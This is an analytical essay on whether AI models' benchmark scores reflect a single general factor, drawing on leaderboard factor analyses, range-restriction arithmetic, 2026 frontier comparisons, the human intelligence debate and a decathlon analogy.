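In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to remove the effect of model size from the correlations between task scores. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Across 4,395 leaderboard models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles in logic, language and common sense, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve of score against model size for each task and compared only how far models were above or below the curve. The average correlation fell substantially, to 0.48, but models that beat others of the same size on one task still tended to beat them on other tasks.

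Kearns argues that the dominant factor in ordinary analyses is largely a stand-in for model size. In his simplest statistical model, that factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between AI models on it. When he added size and replaced straight-line relations with S-shaped ones, he found three factors instead of one dominant factor, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. But using S-shaped relations without size produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The S-shaped relations therefore seem to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little further difference.

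Hardy and colleagues have better evidence for the role of size. They controlled for who submitted each model and how it was post-trained, and found that the general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters, while the parts specific to each benchmark mostly did not. The main exception was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where larger models gained more than the general factor would predict. This makes sense because the test rewards stored knowledge.

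Developers of the leading models rarely publish model sizes, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the first factor. Removing the part of every score that followed the date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, so the general factor is noticeably weaker after the adjustment but still accounts for most of the common variation. The adjustment may remove too much, because newer models really are better and a forecaster wants to keep that progress in the data. For catch-up time, the part that follows the date mostly reflects the pace of general progress, while the remaining spread is more informative about how models of the same period differ.

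### Why the reported share runs from a half to 95%

Epoch AI's earlier component analysis is at the low end, with the first component capturing about half of the variation. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) is at the high end, reporting 95% for cybersecurity tests. These figures are hard to compare because they measure different things and come from different data.

| Analysis | Models or model settings | Tests | What the share refers to | Share |
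|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | One factor, all variation | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor in a bifactor model, all variation | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, all variation | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest of five factors, common variation only | 72% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Largest of three factors, common variation only | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component, all variation | 79% |
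| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | First component, all variation | 76% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, all variation | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | First component, all variation | 95% |

Kearns's 72% and Zhu's 75% exclude variation specific to a single test. That variation reflects the specific ability that lets one model hold one record, so neither figure can replace $\lambda^2$. Both figures also depend on the number of factors, since a factor analysis with only one factor would attribute 100% of the common variation to it by definition. They also depend on rotation, which can spread general strength over several factors.

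The first component explains a larger share when the tests cover a narrow range of skills. The 95% comes from ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, which probably require similar skills. Krakauer's five benchmarks include two mathematics tests, and with only five tests the first component also reflects more of what is peculiar to each. Near-duplicates are common even in collections that look varied. Sha and Zhao found that BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, two of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that a typical benchmark has another that predicts it almost perfectly. The number of dimensions rises when the tests are more varied. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) estimates about seven for 31 benchmarks that range from mathematics to writing, though all 49 models were leading ones, which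 also makes a single factor less dominant.

Near-copies of models are harder to deal with. Many leaderboard entries are small modifications or mixtures of a few original models, and Hardy and colleagues warn that this makes the sample look much larger than it is. Thousands of entries may represent only a few independent attempts to build a model. Zhu's 96 entries have a milder form of the problem, because one model can appear several times with different settings for how long it reasons.

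Missing scores also affect which models are compared. Zhu's snapshot contained 548 entries, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Krakauer's component analysis included only 19 of its 39 models. Epoch AI instead calculated each correlation from whichever models had scores on both benchmarks, and required only five in common. A correlation based on five models is very imprecise, and each pair of benchmarks may involve different models. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025 while another covers only models since December 2024, so the first will tend to show higher correlations.

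This helps explain why Epoch AI can report both a median correlation of 0.73 and a first component that captures about half of the variation. By the formula above, a first component that captures only half implies an average correlation below 0.5. The two analyses must therefore differ in their models, benchmarks or treatment of missing scores, so neither figure is a fixed property of language models.

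The first component also explains less of the variation when the columns are single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers 16 AI systems, it explains 67% of the variation between benchmark scores but only 32% of the variation between results on individual tasks. Averaging over many tasks cancels out luck, but it also hides real differences in which tasks each system can do. These differences matter most for the item-level envelope, which may be far above the best single model even when benchmark scores correlate strongly.

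### What the general factor could be

In the first paper, Ilić called the factor general intelligence. A year later, Ilić and Gignac more cautiously called it "artificial general ability". One reason was that they had no tests of spatial ability. Another was that they couldn't tell whether the models showed intelligence, which they define by performance on new tasks, or achievement, which can come from having learned similar material.

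The two readings lead to different forecasts. If the factor is intelligence in this sense, general progress should also raise scores on tasks that no benchmark covers yet. If it is achievement, scores may rise together mainly because developers train their models on material that resembles all the popular tests. In that case, one model could match the envelope on those tests, as forecast, but fall short of it on unfamiliar work.

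Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for AI models and found that, across ten models, the overall score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. But one part, a picture version of Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. In these puzzles, a model must work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. Ten models are too few to establish that the true correlation is near zero, but the result is a reason not to assume that every new test will follow the general factor.

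Shared training data could make scores rise and fall together even without a single underlying ability. Models built from the same original model inherit its strengths and weaknesses, and separate developers train on much of the same public text. If this is the main cause, scores will keep rising together only as long as developers keep using similar data. A company with unusual private data in one field could set a record there that other companies' general progress doesn't quickly overtake. Leaked test questions can also raise scores together, because a model that has seen the answers to several benchmarks will score well on all of them but worse on fresh questions.

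If size is the main cause, a forecast depends on whether developers keep making larger models and whether larger models keep scoring higher. Size would help predict when scores rise overall, but not so much which of several equally large models will hold a given record. Kearns's remaining correlation of 0.48 suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. For the leading models, Zhu found that training compute added little once release date was accounted for. Release date reflects better data and training methods as well as larger models, so a forecast based on it assumes that all of these keep improving at about the same rate.

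These explanations are compatible, and each would make scores correlate positively, so the share of variation can't distinguish between them. Comparing models trained in different ways is more informative. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). Hardy and colleagues found that models set up for instructions did much better on the part of performance specific to an instruction-following test and worse on the part specific to MuSR, though the second effect was much less consistent. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences between the models may explain the results. But both results fit the trade-offs in the one-factor calculation, which barely changed the correlations but still made the envelope harder to match.

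Even where scores correlate strongly, the model with the best average can be far from the top on a particular test. In Sha and Zhao's data, the model with the highest plain average across the six benchmarks ranked 441st out of 4,576 on MATH. The top of the overall ranking also depended on how the overall score was calculated. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

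## Do the best models also resemble one another?

Scores on different tests correlate much less among the leading models than among all models. Much of this drop is statistical, because limiting any comparison to good models shrinks the correlations, even if those models are no more specialised than the rest. In 2026, different models have the best scores on different tests, but the studies that report growing specialisation haven't yet separated it from this statistical effect.

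### Why correlations shrink at the top

As Epoch AI noted, almost any test will rank two models released years apart in the same order. Such pairs raise every correlation between tests, but they don't help predict which of two models from the same month is better at mathematics.

Range restriction occurs when a correlation weakens because only cases from a narrow band are compared. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 across a large population of models, with normally distributed scores and a variance of 1 on each test. The sum of a model's two scores then has a variance of 3.6, and their difference has a variance of 0.4. The correlation is the variance of the sum minus the variance of the difference, divided by the total of the two variances, or $3.2/4=0.8$. Keeping only the models with the highest sums reduces the variance of the sum but not of the difference, so the correlation falls.

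| Models kept | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Best half | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Best tenth | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Best hundredth | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.07 |

The difference between the two scores reflects specialisation, and its spread is the same in every row. The leaders could therefore be exactly as specialised as the other models, even with a correlation near zero between their scores. Psychologists have debated a similar weakening of correlations among people of high ability.

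Real scores follow the same pattern. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models from ten developers on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two scores. On average, a model's GPQA score was 0.513 points higher for each additional point on SWE-bench, with a scatter of 8.2 points around the fitted line. Among twelve of these models that scored 74 or more on SWE-bench, the correlation was only 0.19.

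Range restriction is enough to explain the whole fall in correlation. The standard deviation of SWE-bench scores is about 17 points in the full panel but 2.4 among the twelve, so the line gives a spread of only $0.513\times2.4\approx1.2$ points in their GPQA scores. If the scatter around the line stayed at 8.2 points, the expected correlation would be $1.2/\sqrt{1.2^2+8.2^2}=0.15$. With only twelve models, a single one can also change the correlation substantially. Without Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has an unusually low GPQA score of 74.1, it rises from 0.19 to 0.49.

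The scatter around the line measures specialisation better than the correlation does. The twelve models typically lie about 5 points from Amin's line, compared with 8 for the whole panel, so they are more alike in points. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the twelve models average 87% on GPQA, and at that level a given difference in ability changes the score by about half as many points as it would at 70%.

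### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer makes the most direct case that the general factor has weakened. His first component's 90% share comes from the scores of 19 models on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. He then fitted a straight line of score against release date for each benchmark and analysed how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores.

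Removing this trend reduced the first component's share to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. Models that scored well for their time on one benchmark therefore tended to do so on the others. Parallel analysis still kept only one component.

To follow the general factor through time, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and used the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond.

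| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest while all developers were building larger models in much the same way, and weakened when they turned to reasoning, tools and specialised training for code. But the figure of 64% comes from four models and four benchmarks. He acknowledges that this is too little data even to run the parallel analysis, so he treats the apparent second factor in that period as descriptive only.

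The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is also weak evidence. For a single pair of benchmarks, a drop in correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 is smaller than its standard error with samples of eight and seven models. Averaging over six pairs helps only a little, because all six pairs use the same few models.

Range restriction could have produced much of this fall. Krakauer found a similar fall on all five benchmarks, from 92% to 77%, and argues that it must be real because models within a period are nearly contemporary. However, the period with the 92% figure lasted thirteen months and included very unequal models. His general score runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest, and in that period Llama 2 70B Chat scored 0 and GPT-4 scored 58. By the next period the average benchmark score had risen from 59% to 80%, which left less room for models to differ.

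He also reports that the general factor changed direction, weighting the benchmarks differently, when DeepSeek V3 entered the data. The change was small, at 6.4 degrees, and the old and new weights are still more than 99% aligned. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set of 19 models turns the factor by 5.6 degrees, so most of the change comes from that one model.

### Negative correlations after removing the general component

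Krakauer bases his evidence for trade-offs on what remains after he subtracts the first component from every score. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are then negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain on one kind of task at the expense of another.

Subtracting a component produces negative correlations by itself. Let $e_{ij}$ be the remainder of model $i$'s score on test $j$, and $w_j$ the test's weight in the component. The subtraction takes out everything that lies along the weighted sum, so for every model

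$$\sum_j w_j\,e_{ij}=0.$$

If a model's remainder is positive on one test, its remainders on the other tests must be negative on balance. With $p$ tests, equal weights and remainders of equal variance $s^2$, the variance of the sum is $p\,s^2+p(p-1)\,s^2\,\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between remainders. This variance has to be zero, which gives

$$\bar r=-\frac{1}{p-1}.$$

For five tests, the subtraction forces an average of −0.25. Krakauer's weights are almost equal, between 0.44 and 0.46, and his average is −0.24, so it would have been about the same even if no developer had faced a trade-off.

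Krakauer also points out that four of the six pairs in his four-benchmark analysis are negative in both of the middle periods. With four tests, the pairs must average −0.33, so most would probably be negative in both periods anyway.

The individual correlations are more informative than their average because they divide the benchmarks into two groups. The remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Between the groups, the remainders for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80, and those for HumanEval and GPQA Diamond at −0.68. Krakauer interprets the groups as reasoning and execution.

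One group of tests is also harder than the other, so a single ability could produce the same contrast. As models improve, their scores on easy tests rise early and then level off, while their scores on hard tests rise late. A linear component can't fit these curves. Mid-strength models therefore score above its predictions on easy tests and below them on hard tests, and the strongest and weakest models show the reverse pattern.

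The negative correlations are therefore very weak evidence for trade-offs. When only the time trend is removed, the correlations are all positive, which counts against trade-offs. But the positive correlations don't rule trade-offs out, because including a trade-off in the one-factor calculation barely changed the correlations.

### Epoch AI's second component

Epoch AI's second component is only borderline significant, but it offers a different kind of evidence because it picks out a recognisable group of models. Its largest positive weights are on tests where models act using tools: 0.42 on The Agent Company, which simulates office work, 0.37 on OSUniverse and 0.35 on OSWorld, which both involve operating a computer, and 0.33 on a factory-building game. Its largest negative weights are −0.35 and −0.28 on two visual tests and −0.26 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

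The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest are all from OpenAI. They include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so the component isn't just another measure of overall strength.

The result is so close to the borderline that Epoch AI's handling of missing scores could matter. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and took each model's best score across reasoning settings. It then converted the scores to log-odds and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This erases any unusual strength that a model has on a test it never took. But it could also exaggerate a family resemblance. If the models most similar to one Claude model are other Claude models, a weakness measured in one of them is copied to those that didn't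 take the test. The direction of the overall error is hard to guess.

Newer scores suggest that this difference between developers has faded. In Amin's data, Anthropic's models had GPQA scores 6.9 points below the line on average, while Google's were 5.5 points above it. Older and smaller Claude models account for most of Anthropic's gap. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.9 points below the line, and Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were 3.5 and 2.9 points above it. A model's position also depends on its settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 moved by 7.8 points relative to the line when it had more computing time to answer.

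Claude's weaknesses in mathematics and vision have also shrunk or disappeared on some tests. The launch table on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page (September 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, below Astra's 97.6% but above the 83.0% of OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, Anthropic reports that Claude's score rose from 44.8% with Fable 5.1 to 73.4% with Fable 5.2, slightly above the Google and OpenAI models in the same table. A developer that works on a known weakness can evidently remove it quickly.

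### Which models lead in 2026

The leading models are often close in overall strength, so even small differences in specific abilities can change their order from test to test. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests on all developers' models, scored Claude Fable 5 four points ahead of the next model. By mid-July, one model was within three points of it and another within one point. Stanford HAI also describes performance at the frontier as converging.

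*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) describes the frontier of July 2026 as fragmented by task. Claude Fable 5 led SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, with 80.0% against 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol led Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line, and Agents' Last Exam, which tests long professional tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The previous record was Sol's 7.8%.

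These leads were large, but few models held them. On 14 tests from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.6, Sol averaged 97.6% of the best score, and Sol and Fable 5 between them had the best score on all 14. However, OpenAI chose the tests, and four of the six models compared were its own.

Some of the leads were also short-lived or narrow. By September, Opus 5 had narrowly passed Sol on Agents' Last Exam, by 55.5% to 53.6%, and Astra had passed both. Astra also reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI ran it with two changed settings. Opus 5 had set an earlier record on ARC-AGI-3, but Kaliaperumal reports that it was statistically tied with two other models on Witness, a separate set of puzzles. A record on one test can therefore overstate a specific ability.

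Astra still trailed Fable 5.1 on some measures, scoring 57.2% against 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 61.2 against 65.7 on Artificial Analysis' overall index.

Anthropic's November table gives a more recent comparison, with seven tests on which four leading models from three developers all have scores.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
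| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | 74.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 66.1 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| Chartography (charts) | 73.4 | 64.4 | 71.0 | 72.5 |

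Fable 5.2 leads on six of the seven tests. The other three models average between 60.0 and 62.4, and their order often changes from test to test. Among these three, Gemini is best on three tests, and Opus and Astra on two each. The average rank correlation between tests is 0.43 across all four models but −0.14 without Fable 5.2. Adding one stronger model is therefore enough to make a moderate general factor appear where there seemed to be none.

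We can measure specialisation among the three close models by subtracting each model's average and each test's average from the scores. The remaining differences have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Some of this spread is measurement error. For example, OpenAI gives Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, while Anthropic's table gives it 68.1%. The spread is also small next to recent progress, since Fable 5.2 scored 16 points higher than Fable 5.1 on average over the same seven tests. But Anthropic chose these tests, and others might show larger differences.

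### Is specialisation growing?

The leading models clearly have different strengths, but there is no good evidence that these differences are growing. The fall in Krakauer's figures could come from small samples and a narrower range of models. Amin's top models have a low correlation but no unusual scatter. The 2026 launch tables show some very large leads, such as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, but also old weaknesses that disappeared in a single release. Specialisation could still be growing on tasks that developers don't include in their tables.

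Trends in specialisation are hard to measure partly because the tests change so quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* page already marks Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierCode 1.1 as legacy tests, although developers and researchers were using them to compare leading models in the summer of 2026. An apparent change in specialisation between July and November could easily result from a change in the tests.

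To settle the question, one tester would have to run the leading models of two periods on the same varied tests, with no missing scores. Each period should cover a few months and include separately trained models from many developers, rather than several settings of one model. The tests would need to be hard enough to separate the newer models, but not so hard that the older ones score near zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* comes close to this for a single date. Its index covers nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, under the same conditions for every model. It repeats five of the nine tests three or five times each, which would help separate specific abilities from luck.

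An analyst doesn't need very many models to compare the spread of specific abilities, in log-odds, instead of correlations. With ten models and twelve tests that don't overlap much, the spread is estimated from $9\times11=99$ independent differences, and its standard error is about 7%. Comparing two such samples could reveal a change in the spread of about a fifth. A correlation of 0.5 between two tests across the same ten models would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.86, which is far too wide to detect a trend.

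## What does the debate over general intelligence in humans add?

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study people, and they have argued for more than a century about what its general factor means. Their arguments bear on the envelope because human and AI test data have the same form: many test-takers, many tests, and positive correlations between nearly all the scores. Human records also form an envelope, since different people hold them.

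### Spearman's finding

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Spearman compared schoolchildren's powers of discrimination in three senses with three people's gradings of their intelligence. All nine correlations were positive; the lowest was 0.25 and the average was 0.38. Measurement error weakens correlations, so Spearman corrected for it in two ways, got 0.60 and 0.54, and adopted the lower figure. The theory he built on such results is the one-factor model with noise added.

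Ilić and Gignac estimate that scores on modern ability tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, and that the general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variation. Both figures are lower than those for most collections of AI models. In the one-factor calculation, a correlation of 0.45 puts the envelope of five equally able people 0.86 standard deviations above a typical member of the group, compared with 0.52 at a correlation of 0.8. It would be unfair to conclude that people are more specialised than AI models, because a human sample as mixed as most samples of models, from toddlers to professors, would also have much higher correlations.

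### Four ways to produce the same correlations

Spearman attributed the correlations between tests to one general ability that contributes to all of them. If he was right, two tests should be uncorrelated among people with equal general ability. This was nearly true in his own data but not in larger collections of tests, so later psychologists kept the general factor and added narrower factors to explain the remaining correlations.

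By 1914, Godfrey Thomson had seen that the data didn't require a general factor (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*). He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. In his model, two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

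Suppose there are 1,000 such processes, equally important and completely uncorrelated across people, and each test adds up a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250. If each process has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 500 and each pair a covariance of 250, so the correlation is

$$\frac{250}{\sqrt{500\times500}}=0.5.$$

Suppose people have 1,000 independent mental processes that matter equally, and each test uses a random half of them. A factor analysis of ten such tests would find one general factor that accounts for half of the variation in scores, which is about the usual figure for humans. Yet the expected number of processes used by all ten tests is $1{,}000\times(1/2)^{10}$, or about one, and that process contributes only a five-hundredth of the variation in each score.

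Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by development. Skills that start out independent help one another grow, as language helps reasoning and reasoning helps language. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, borrow the equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

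$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+a_i\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of skill $i$, $a_i$ its growth rate, $K_i$ the limit it would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ how strongly skill $j$ helps it. Growth stops when $x_i=K_i+\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$, so each skill settles at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. If two skills have $M=0.25$ in both directions, and their limits are independent across people with equal spread, their final levels correlate at $2\times0.25/(1+0.25^2)=0.47$. With ten skills that all help one another, $M=0.075$ is enough for a correlation of 0.5.

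Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway published in 2016, modifies Thomson's account. In this theory, each test question needs several processes. Some belong to one domain, such as language, while others, such as control of attention, serve many domains. Tests draw on these general processes more often, but according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, no single process is necessary for every question. Performance also isn't a simple sum of the strengths of a person's processes. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a person can make up for a weak process with others in the same domain, but a strong general process can't make up for a weak general process.

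Suppose attention is such a bottleneck, so that a person solves a question only if they stay attentive and have the skill it requires. They have enough skill for 90% of verbal questions and 60% of spatial ones. If they stay attentive half the time, they score 45% and 30%. If their attention never lapses, they score 90% and 60%. Poor attention therefore lowers both scores and narrows the gap between them from 30 points to 15.

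Correlations can therefore do very little to show which model is correct. *Network Models* shows that mutualism with equal interactions implies exactly the same covariances as one factor with equal loadings, and *Measuring mental capacity* calls Thomson's and Spearman's models "statistically indistinguishable". The earlier calculation of the envelope gap assumes only normal scores with given correlations, so it holds whichever of these models is correct.

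But the explanations have different consequences for training. If practice on a test improves only Spearman's specific ability, scores on other tests don't change. In the Thomson example, improving all 500 processes behind one test would raise scores on every other test by half as much. In the two-skill mutualism example, raising one skill's limit raises the other skill by a quarter as much. Under process overlap, better attention raises scores only on tests where attention was limiting them. A forecaster who expects work on one AI record to bring a model closer to the others is relying on one of these mechanisms, and a large general factor can't show which one operates.

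### Is the general factor a myth?

*g, a Statistical Myth*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), is the best-known statement of this problem. When all the correlations between tests are positive, it follows mathematically that the leading factor has positive loadings on every test. Shalizi generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variation on average. In the first set it accounted for 56%, which rose to 68% when he dropped the test that fitted worst.

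Shalizi then simulated a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which were common to all the tests. In one run, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variation, and the data easily passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough. Over a thousand repeats, a single factor accounted for 29% on average. He also suspects that psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, which would build the general factor into the tests. He grants that a single underlying ability could exist, but argues that positive correlations are no evidence for it.

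Dalliard, a pseudonymous blogger, replied in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that psychologists have repeatedly tried and failed to build tests of separate abilities. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery gave no role to a general factor, yet all its 29 subtests correlate positively, from 0.05 to 0.73. In another study, one group of people took three batteries with a total of 42 tests. All 861 correlations between tests were positive, and the general factors of the three batteries were statistically indistinguishable. This is a good answer to the charge that test selection creates the correlations, because the designers of separate batteries couldn't have arranged for their results to agree.

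The debate is less conclusive about what causes the correlations between abilities. Dalliard repeats an objection by the psychologist Arthur Jensen, that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare another that normally correlates strongly with it. If the two shared many processes, both should suffer. van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust such evidence is. They also report a dispute over mutualism, which seems to imply that correlations should grow during childhood. A critic found the general factor stable from the age of three, but defenders of the theory reject the test's premise that correlations should grow.

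Dalliard argues more convincingly that the general factor can be useful whatever causes it. Height, for example, is the sum of many bone lengths, but it is still one dimension on which people differ. Such a measure is enough for prediction within a stable population, but not when the population changes, because predicting what happens to height when one bone grows requires knowing how the bones are connected. Forecasts about AI usually involve a changing population, since each new generation of models comes from changed training methods.

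### A strong factor and an uneven profile

A general factor describes how test-takers differ from one another. Van der Maas and colleagues warn that it doesn't imply a single module for intelligence in each brain. It also doesn't imply that each person scores evenly across tests. If ten tests use the IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, each of a person's scores varies around the level their general ability predicts, with a standard deviation of $15\times\sqrt{0.5}=10.6$ points. Their best and worst scores should then be about 33 points apart. At a correlation of 0.8, the difference is still about 21 points.

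Correlations also don't reflect how hard each test is. Suppose three AI agents succeed at 79%, 69% and 59% of the tasks of one type, and at 25%, 15% and 5% of another. The correlation is 1 and the general factor accounts for all the variation between agents, yet each agent's success rate is 54 points lower on the second type.

The top pair of figures is real. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform on work inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) treats the other 75% of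 the serving tasks as failures. But the estimate counts only unaided successes, so people may well have completed some of those tasks with an agent.

These rates depend on which tasks researchers chose to hand over, and a typical monitoring task may be easier. That doesn't affect the argument here, because an agent can be far better at one part of a job than another even if a single factor perfectly ranks all agents on both parts.

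If all models find the same tasks hard, the envelope's shape is a good guide to the shape of the next model's profile. This kind of unevenness therefore doesn't make the envelope misleading, whereas specialisation does. In the invented example, the envelope is the best agent's profile, 79% and 25%.

### Do abilities come apart among the able?

Spearman also proposed that abilities correlate less strongly among more able people, which psychologists call his law of diminishing returns. If AI models followed the same law, the envelope gap could widen as models improved, even if developers didn't deliberately specialise them.

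There is decent evidence in people for Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which says that scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly at higher levels of ability. In 1989 Detterman and Daniel divided the people who had taken two of the Wechsler intelligence tests into five ability groups, and found correlations up to about twice as high in the least able group as in the most able. Tucker-Drob's 2009 analysis of 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101 also supported the law, using models that allowed a nonlinear relation between general ability and test scores. Dalliard reports that tests of specific abilities added little to a general score when psychologists predicted performance in training or at work in the US Air Force, but that specific scores can add a substantial amount among people with very high IQs.

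The bottleneck in process overlap theory is one possible reason. In the attention example, the same difference in skill changed scores by 15 points for the inattentive person and 30 points for the attentive one. Van der Maas and colleagues note that mutualism can also reproduce such an effect.

The main objection is that the pattern may come from the tests. On an easy test, able people bunch near the maximum, where small slips decide their order, so correlations between tests fall in that group. On a very hard test, less able people bunch near zero, and the correlations fall among them instead. In 2013 Murray, Dixon and Johnson showed that lopsided score distributions can create an apparent law of diminishing returns even when the underlying relation is the same at every level of ability. The law probably holds to some extent in people, but the size of the effect is uncertain because it depends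 so heavily on the choice of tests.

Researchers on human intelligence have a good way to control for range restriction, which is to compare the two ends of the ability range. In the earlier example of two tests that correlate at 0.8, the correlation among the best tenth of models was 0.21. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so the correlation among the worst tenth would also be 0.21, and only a difference between the two ends would support the law. Most of the evidence for growing specialisation among AI models lacks this control, because it compares the leaders with everyone, or one period with another. Adding the control would be difficult, because a benchmark hard enough to separate the leading models usually leaves the weakest ones near zero.

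### Ten world records and one decathlete

The decathlon is unusual in that one official scale can score both the human envelope and the best single competitor. World Athletics, the sport's governing body, uses a formula for each event to convert marks into points. For the 100 metres, a time of $T$ seconds earns $25.4347\times(18-T)^{1.81}$ points, rounded down. The table gives the points for the men's world records at the end of 2025 and for the marks with which Kevin Mayer of France set the decathlon record in 2018.

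| Event | World record | Points | Mayer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 9.58 s | 1,202 | 10.55 s | 963 |
| Long jump | 8.95 m | 1,312 | 7.80 m | 1,010 |
| Shot put | 23.56 m | 1,323 | 16.00 m | 851 |
| High jump | 2.45 m | 1,244 | 2.05 m | 850 |
| 400 metres | 43.03 s | 1,164 | 48.42 s | 889 |
| 110-metre hurdles | 12.80 s | 1,135 | 13.75 s | 1,007 |
| Discus | 75.56 m | 1,416 | 50.54 m | 882 |
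| Pole vault | 6.30 m | 1,331 | 5.45 m | 1,051 |
| Javelin | 98.48 m | 1,331 | 71.90 m | 918 |
| 1,500 metres | 3:26.00 | 1,218 | 4:36.11 | 705 |
| Total | | 12,676 | | 9,126 |

Mayer, the best all-round athlete, has 72% of the envelope's points, an average gap of 355 points per event. The envelope is lowest in the hurdles, which was one of Mayer's best events, and highest in the discus, where he was below his own average. Across the ten events, the rank correlation between his scores and the envelope's is 0.02. Someone who used the records to predict a future champion's scores would overestimate them and learn almost nothing about which events would be the champion's strongest.

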